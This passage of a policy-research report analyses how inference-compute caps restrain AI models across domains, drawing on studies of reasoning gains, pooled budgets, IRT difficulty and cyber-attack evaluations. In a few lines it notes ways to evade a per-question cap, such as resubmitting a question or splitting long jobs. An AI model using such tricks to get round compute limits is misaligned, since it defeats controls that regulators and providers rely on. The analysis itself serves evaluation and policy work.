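where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In plain words, however long the model reasons, its answer cannot contain more information about the fact than the model had to begin with. If there are m equally likely answers, the error rate is at least

1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m.

When the model has no information about a birthday, m is 365, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. The true rate is higher, because a random guess is wrong 99.7% of the time.

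In mathematics, the question and the general rules of the subject usually determine the answer, so longer reasoning can help even with a calculation the model has never seen.

The theorem does not establish how common such unlearned facts are, and Zhao and colleagues accept that compute can help when a model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it at first. GPT-5's improvement on SimpleQA suggests this happens often. The theorem also assumes that no outside verifier supplies information about the answer. Someone who could check each guess would eventually get the right birthday from a model that had never learned it.

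### Why the ranking of school subjects is partly misleading

*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, Gao and Wu, 2025) tested 15 models on MMLU questions, first without reasoning and then with it, and grouped the benchmark's 57 subjects into 13 domains. On average, reasoning added 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered scores by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Mathematics was among the three domains with the largest gains for all 15 models, and physics was for 14.

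The study did not adjust for difficulty or for how well the models did before reasoning. Its own formula shows why this matters. If F is the share of questions a model answers correctly without reasoning, then

gain = (1 − F) × correction rate − F × spoiling rate,

where the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that reasoning puts right, and the spoiling rate is the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Yang, Gao and Wu call the second effect overthinking.

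Over the whole benchmark, reasoning corrected 36.5% of the questions Qwen 7B had answered wrong without it and introduced errors in 11.4% of those it had answered right. If those rates were the same in every subject, a subject that started at 40% would gain 17 points and one that started at 85% would lose 4. The small losses in history and political science could therefore come from high starting scores, rather than from a difference in how reasoning affects answers in those subjects.

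Starting scores cannot explain the result for mathematics so easily. Qwen 7B gained 27.6 points in mathematics. At the average rates, it would have needed a starting score of about 19% to gain that much, which is worse than guessing among MMLU's four options. The model must have corrected an unusually large share of its wrong answers in mathematics, changed an unusually small share of its right answers to wrong ones, or both.

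That is reasonable evidence that reasoning helps more in mathematics than in the average subject. It does not show whether the difference remains at equal difficulty, because many of the questions the model misses in one subject may be near misses, while those it misses in another are far beyond it. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* sorts questions from the related MMLU-Pro benchmark by difficulty, but reports the gains for all subjects together. Sorting by both subject and difficulty would be a better test than either study.

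Yang, Gao and Wu found a similar contrast on two other benchmarks. Gains ranged from 20.9 to 40.2 points on MathQA and from −8.5 to 14.3 on MedQA. The ranges do not overlap, but the benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as subject.

### Easy questions that get worse with reasoning

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The correct answer is always 2. All the models tested were nearly perfect at this with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. With irrelevant code instead of probabilities, it fell to about 80%.

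This experiment controls for difficulty better than most because the underlying question stays the same. On standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K, accuracy stayed high when models reasoned for longer. Two sets of questions can therefore both be easy at a low compute budget but differ in how accuracy changes as compute increases.

However, the difference comes from the irrelevant information rather than the domain, since both sets involve simple arithmetic. A longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to use that information. The difference also depends on the model. On the version with computer code, o3's accuracy rose with more reasoning, while DeepSeek R1's hardly changed.

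The largest fall was in DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractors, which dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. This fall is also the hardest to interpret, because Gema and colleagues ranked five answers to each question by length, and long answers may come from attempts that are already going badly. The fall did not appear when they varied the requested budget directly.

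*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same ranking method on four existing benchmarks. Without distractors (irrelevant text), longer answers were less accurate on a test of social bias and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but more accurate on multi-step questions and customer-service tasks. Longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks once distractors were added. Distractors can therefore reverse the apparent benefit of longer answers in a domain. The study did not match the benchmarks for difficulty, and its ranking method has the same weakness.

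Extra compute can also lower accuracy within a subject that usually benefits from it. *KCSAT-ML* reports such drops in school mathematics on both the easiest and the hardest questions, with difficulty measured by Korean students' error rates. A drop on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that extra compute lowers accuracy across a whole domain.

### Three domains with calibrated difficulty

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) come close to the needed comparison in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, although they set out to study something else. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold). For each domain, they estimated each problem's difficulty with one-parameter IRT from 32 models' results. They then compared six reasoning models with ordinary models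 from the same families.

The study's main outcome is the path of a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. A path is direct if the straight-line distance between its ends is large compared with its total length. Harder problems lead to longer answers, which almost automatically have less direct paths. In programming, harder problems therefore seemed to produce much less direct paths in reasoning models, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. Adjusting for answer length changed the correlation to +0.41.

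The difference between reasoning and ordinary models was large in programming, smaller in mathematics and almost absent in satisfiability. This suggests that the effect of reasoning training on internal processing varies by domain, but the difference does not directly measure how many more problems a larger budget solves. Difficulty was also calibrated separately in each domain, so the three scales are not linked.

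The ability estimates are more useful here because, in one-parameter IRT, the difference in ability between two models equals the difference in their log-odds of success on any question, whatever its difficulty. Comparing each reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart therefore adjusts for the difficulty mix within a domain, and the three domains' ability scales don't need to share a zero point. The table shows the average difference for the six pairs and the success rate it implies for the reasoning model on a question that the ordinary model solves half the time. The differences are calculated from Gjølbye and colleagues' ability estimates.

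| Domain | Average difference in ability | Range across pairs | Implied success rate of the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.9 | 94% |
| Satisfiability | 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.1 | 67% |
| Mathematics | 0.2 | −0.4 to 1.0 | 55% |

On questions of equal starting difficulty, reasoning models appear to have a much larger advantage in programming than in the other two domains. This is surprising because mathematics gained most on MMLU. One likely reason is that the MMLU baseline had models answer without any reasoning, while the ordinary models here could write out a worked solution in mathematics before answering.

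Marking may also have reduced the differences in mathematics and satisfiability. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an estimated mathematical ability of 1.02, far below the 3.49 of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, plausibly because some of its answers were cut off or unreadable and counted as wrong. Other models' answers may have had the same problem. Satisfiability questions have only two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. One-parameter IRT does not account for guessing, so it overestimates weak models' ability and understates the gap between them and strong models.

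This comparison would not measure returns to compute even if the adjustment for difficulty were perfect, because the reasoning models had extra training as well as longer answers. That training may have covered programming more thoroughly than satisfiability. Researchers would have to vary the compute budget of a single model to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers.

Gjølbye and colleagues have released their models' answers, usually with five runs per problem, which could support a first attempt at comparing domains at equal difficulty under repeated sampling. Other researchers could use some of the runs to sort the problems by success rate and the others to measure the gain from extra attempts. Five runs would be enough to compare easy and medium problems across the three domains, but not the hardest ones, since a model with a 5% chance of success fails all five times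 77% of the time.

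## Which domains does a compute cap restrain once difficulty is counted?

Comparing domains at equal difficulty isolates the effect of the subject, but a compute cap applies to whatever tasks people bring. If a hospital's questions are mostly easy for a model and an engineering firm's are mostly hard, an estimate of the cap's effect should include that difference. The estimate should use the difficulty mix of the real tasks, which may be very different from the available benchmark's.

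A cap's restraint is the score at a stated higher budget minus the score at the cap, averaged over the difficulty of the tasks that matter. If w is the share of those tasks at each level of difficulty, then

restraint = the sum over levels of w × (score at the higher budget − score at the cap).

Which tasks matter depends on the purpose of the cap. Someone estimating how much it would hinder a hospital would test models on the questions that doctors ask. Someone trying to prevent cyberattacks would test them on the tasks involved in an attack, and would want the cap to restrain models strongly there.

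### A cap of ten attempts

Suppose that a cap allows 10 attempts at each question, with a perfect verifier. For the easy, medium and hard questions of benchmarks A, B and C (p = 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001), it has these effects:

| Questions | Score at the cap | Loss against 100 attempts | Loss against 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 65% | 35 | 35 |
| Hard | 1% | 9 | 99 |

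The compute cap lowers each benchmark's score by the average of these losses, weighted by the benchmark's mix of easy, medium and hard questions. The last column assumes a better model, for which the medium questions are easy and the hard ones are medium.

| | Against 100 attempts | Against 10,000 attempts | Better model, against 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.8 | 16.9 | 3.5 |
| B | 22.6 | 40.7 | 7.0 |
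| C | 12.0 | 84.4 | 27.9 |

With the original model, a compute cap restrains either domain B or domain C the most, depending on the higher budget, so any claim about restraint has to include that budget.

The better model changes the answer again. In B, ten attempts now solve nearly everything, so the cap's restraint relative to 100 attempts falls by two thirds. In C, the restraint more than doubles, because 100 attempts can now solve the formerly hard questions and ten often cannot. A regulator who measured the restraint before the new model's release would expect the cap to affect B most, but it now affects C four times as much as B.

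Progress can make a cap less restrictive, even in C. Measured against 10,000 attempts, the cap's restraint in C falls from 84.4 points to 27.9 with the better model, because that model needs fewer attempts to solve the same questions.

Developers can make up for lost inference compute by training a stronger model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses ten times less training compute needs about 25 times more inference compute to reach the same performance. If the same trade-off holds in reverse, about five times more training compute would offset a tenfold cut in inference. This rate is an average, and MIRI also found that larger models gain more per token on harder, longer tasks, while smaller models gain more on easier ones.

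The choice of weights can matter as much as the model. If the real work in A's domain has the same mix of task difficulty as benchmark C, the cap lowers the score by 84 points compared with 10,000 attempts, whereas the estimate from A's own benchmark is 17 points.

### What a flat curve can hide

A compute cap would not lower scores on a saturated benchmark made only of easy questions, but the same cap could lower scores on hard questions in that domain by 99 points.

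The opposite mistake is to infer from a flat curve near zero that a domain is safe at larger budgets. If every question has p = 0.0001, going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the score only from 0.1% to 1%, but 10,000 attempts raise it to 63% and 100,000 to almost 100%. A flat curve near zero could also mean that the questions are unsolvable at any budget, like the hard ones in domain D.

Both kinds of plateau appear in one of the UK institute's cyber evaluations. McFadyen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones, the long simulated attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off within that budget. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack. Someone setting a compute cap could not tell these two cases apart just from seeing that both curves were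 flat.

Their definition of a plateau also depends on how many tasks a benchmark has. They call remaining growth weak if, over the last doubling of the token budget, the score rises at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On FrontierMath, they ran each model five times on each of 12 problems under each feedback condition. One extra success in those 60 runs adds 1.7 points, which over a doubling equals a rate of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. A plateau on FrontierMath therefore means only that no run first succeeded between 5 million and 10 million tokens.

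Flat curves also go out of date. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the company Irregular, reports that larger budgets rarely changed cyber results until recently, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allow. A cap justified with the older curves would have become much more restrictive within a year.

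Finally, a curve may be flat because the system uses its tokens badly. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for a single run from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the score rose by only 0.3 points on average. When they divided the 10 million tokens among ten runs and counted the best one, the share of conversations that reached a pass mark rose from 50% to 78%.

That 28-point gain probably overstates what patients would lose under a cap, because picking the best run required the physicians' scoring rubric. When the researchers scored the first or last answer instead of the best one, HealthBench results fell more than those on any other benchmark, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small pilot suggests that a language-model judge can recover much of this loss on some benchmarks.

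### One cap per question or one for the whole workload

When a model solves a question early, a per-question cap leaves its remaining attempts unused. With a pooled budget, the system can use them on other questions. *More Bang for the Buck* analyses this case using coverage@cost, the expected number of distinct problems a system solves for a given total number of attempts.

The paper's method, Reset-and-Discard, works in rounds, much like Zuo and Zhu's basic algorithm, with one attempt per round at every problem still unsolved. With N problems, the results after n rounds are

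problems solved = N × pass@n,

attempts used ≈ N × [1 + (1 − pass@1) + … + (1 − pass@(n − 1))].

The second formula adds up the problems still unsolved at the start of each round. A problem that has already failed several times is probably hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on one with fewer failures. The paper proves that, without information about difficulty, no other way of distributing independent attempts does better on average.

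The main comparison is with solve-to-completion, which retries each problem until it succeeds, then moves to the next. On GSM8K, with as many attempts as there were problems, a small Llama model solved 81% using Reset-and-Discard and 34% using solve-to-completion. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same share of problems.

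Solve-to-completion performs so poorly because a single very hard problem can use up the whole budget. If the unsolved share follows a power law with an exponent b below 1, the average number of attempts needed per problem is infinite, and the number of problems solved grows only as the budget raised to the power b. For the small Llama model on HumanEval, b was about 0.34, so ten times the budget would solve about twice as many problems from a large pool.

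A per-question cap already stops the system from spending thousands of attempts on one problem, so these savings do not measure how much a pooled budget improves on such a cap. Allowing ten attempts per question and stopping at the first success produces the same result as ten rounds of Reset-and-Discard. Pooling helps only by using the attempts left over from questions solved early.

How much of the allowance goes unused depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Under a cap of ten attempts per question, the model uses an average of 3.1 attempts on A, 6.1 on B and 9.0 on C. If it can pool the full allowance across the questions in each benchmark, it has enough for about 75 rounds on A, 22 on B and 11 on C. The table shows how much the cap restrains the model on each benchmark, compared with 100 attempts at every question. The last row also assumes that the system can recognise the hard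 questions in advance and leave them until last.

| Budget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts for each question | 7.8 | 22.6 | 12.0 |
| A pool averaging 10 per question, difficulty unknown | 0.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| A pool averaging 10 per question, difficulty known | 0.2 | 1.5 | 6.8 |

Pooling almost eliminates the restraint in domain A and reduces it by two thirds in B, but makes little difference in C, where most questions use their whole allowance anyway. The most restrained domain changes from B to C, even though the model, the questions and the number of attempts allowed per question stay the same.

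A regulator has even less control over where the losses fall when a cap covers a pool of several domains, because the user decides how to divide the compute among them. Suppose a user has equal numbers of questions from A, B and C and a shared budget averaging ten attempts per question. Reset-and-Discard would use about 4 attempts per question on A, 9 on B and 16 on C, but a user who cared only about C could use the whole budget there.

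Pooling needs a verifier to decide which questions to remove. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the system stops working on a question it has not solved. In a simulation on GSM8K with a verifier that accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, the share of problems solved levelled off at 90.3%, compared with 99.0% for a perfect verifier. A pooled cap may therefore restrain programming less than it restrains legal advice, because tests can check programs.

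### Why better allocation weakens a cap

In benchmark B, limiting the system to an average of ten attempts per question lowers the score by 22.6, 7.3 or 1.5 points, depending on how well the system allocates them. A fixed compute cap therefore becomes less restrictive whenever someone finds a better way to use the compute it allows. With the fourfold saving that Snell and colleagues reported, a system capped at 16 generations would perform almost as well as if the cap were 64, provided it could judge difficulty using little compute.

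Allocation also matters within a single long task. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents between 100,000 and 100 million tokens for open-ended problems with no maximum score, such as speeding up software for graphics chips. They compared solutions in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

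If attempts are independent, the best of n attempts beats the best of m with odds of n to m. Ten times as many attempts therefore always add

400 × log₁₀(10) = 400 points.

The agents often gained faster than this at first, because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four gained more slowly in the combined results, so starting a new session would have been a better use of tokens than continuing the old one. On a packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones, which corresponds to finding a better solution about 82% and 89% of the time. A developer who discovered the three-session arrangement could improve results while staying within a 100-million-token cap.

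Elo ratings avoid the ceiling problem, but they don't show which domains a compute cap restrains most. Taking ten times as many independent samples adds 400 points in every domain, even one where the best and worst attempts hardly differ in quality.

Users can also get around a per-question cap by submitting the same question more than once. If the cap is ten attempts, someone who submits a question ten times gets a hundred, unless the provider recognises the repetition.

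### Evaluations with several token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues made the widest recent comparison, testing six models on five benchmarks. They converted evaluators' usual limits into tokens, then measured how much models gained between those limits and much larger ones. Where the usual limits span a range, the table uses the highest. The fifth column shows the gain that a cap at the usual budget would prevent, given the benchmark's mix of difficulties. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

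| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

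Going by the fifth column, a cap would restrain mathematics and academic questions but hardly affect software. Much of that contrast comes from the budget ranges, since TerminalBench had only 1.4 times its usual budget while Humanity's Last Exam had 78 times. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench gained more than Humanity's Last Exam and nearly as much as FrontierMath. This conversion is rough, especially for TerminalBench, because it extrapolates a small gain to a range that nobody tested. HealthBench is the clearest case of a flat curve, since its score barely changed over a 625-fold increase.

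The mathematics figure is also uncertain. Each FrontierMath problem is worth 8.3 points, and the gain varied widely between models. The problems were also public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when they did not. A cap would therefore lower scores nearly twice as much for users with a reliable way to check answers.

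The study also examined difficulty, measured by the median success rate across models. On every benchmark in this analysis, newer models could solve more tasks than older ones. For FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the narrow cyber tasks, the improvement was greatest on harder tasks. The example above showed the same kind of change, with a better model turning hard questions into medium ones. But the analysis relates difficulty to a model's release date, so it does not show how much a larger budget adds at each level of difficulty.

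AISI comes closer to linking difficulty to budget by measuring difficulty in human working time. It compared the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found that models needed more tokens for tasks that take people longer. A fixed cap therefore stops the longest tasks first. When the cap rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best recent models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14.

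AISI roughly estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. These steps are steeper than AISI's fitted power law, whose exponent is between 0.7 and 1.0, because tokens increase roughly a thousandfold from a minute to an hour while time increases only 60-fold. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend, and the evidence covers only software and cybersecurity.

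A domain may seem to depend on compute simply because its tasks are long. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on a larger task from using more to do better on the same task. If an agent uses ten times the tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost is still the same fraction of the cost of human labour. A per-task cap restricts both uses of compute, but users may avoid some of the restriction on long jobs by dividing them into pieces that each fit under the cap.

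A smooth benchmark curve can also make a cap seem gentler than it is for particular tasks. If attempts at a hard question are independent, a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 22 times as many attempts as a 10% chance. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that for long agent runs, the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies less than independent attempts would suggest. A cap may therefore make some tasks almost impossible and leave others nearly unaffected, even though the average score falls only slightly. They also found it hard to predict which new tasks the next model would solve, so a list of the tasks a cap blocks today may soon be wrong.

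Even within cybersecurity, a cap may affect some kinds of work more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more of Cybench's offensive challenges as their budgets grew, but larger budgets did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on BOTS v1 while using about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models.

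This is at most weak evidence that a cap would restrain attackers more than defenders, an outcome many regulators would welcome. The study compares only one benchmark of each kind and does not match their difficulty, and the contrast between Claude and DeepSeek reflects differences between the models as well as their budgets.

The study also applied lower budgets after the runs had finished, by checking how far each run had got when it reached them. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves similarly. This keeps the model and its behaviour constant, but an agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might plan differently from one with 50 million. Cutting off a long run may therefore exaggerate how much a real cap would restrain the agent.

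### Checks before setting a cap

A cap-setter should ask for evidence that meets these conditions:

1. It states the cap and the higher budget in the same unit, and says whether they apply to each question or to a pool. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

2. It reports the gain at each level of difficulty, with the success rates that define the levels, and estimates how common each level is in the work that matters.

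3. It includes tasks that the model still fails at the higher budget, and extends the budget until the results stop improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can still reach harder tasks with more compute. As METR points out, a score at one fixed expenditure is enough for most purposes only if the curve reliably levels off early.

4. It uses questions that the model is unlikely to have seen, with a checked answer key, and selects answers in a way that users could copy. If the evaluator picks the best answer with the key, the result should also include the score without that help.

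5. It tests the cap itself, with a model that knows the limit and a system that uses the best available allocation. For a workload cap, the system should be free to move compute between questions.

6. It covers the strongest current models, and someone repeats the test when better ones appear. Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes that developers' safety frameworks should also account for realistic use at high budgets. For a cap on dangerous capabilities, the higher budget should be what a well-funded attacker could afford, which may be far more than an ordinary user spends.
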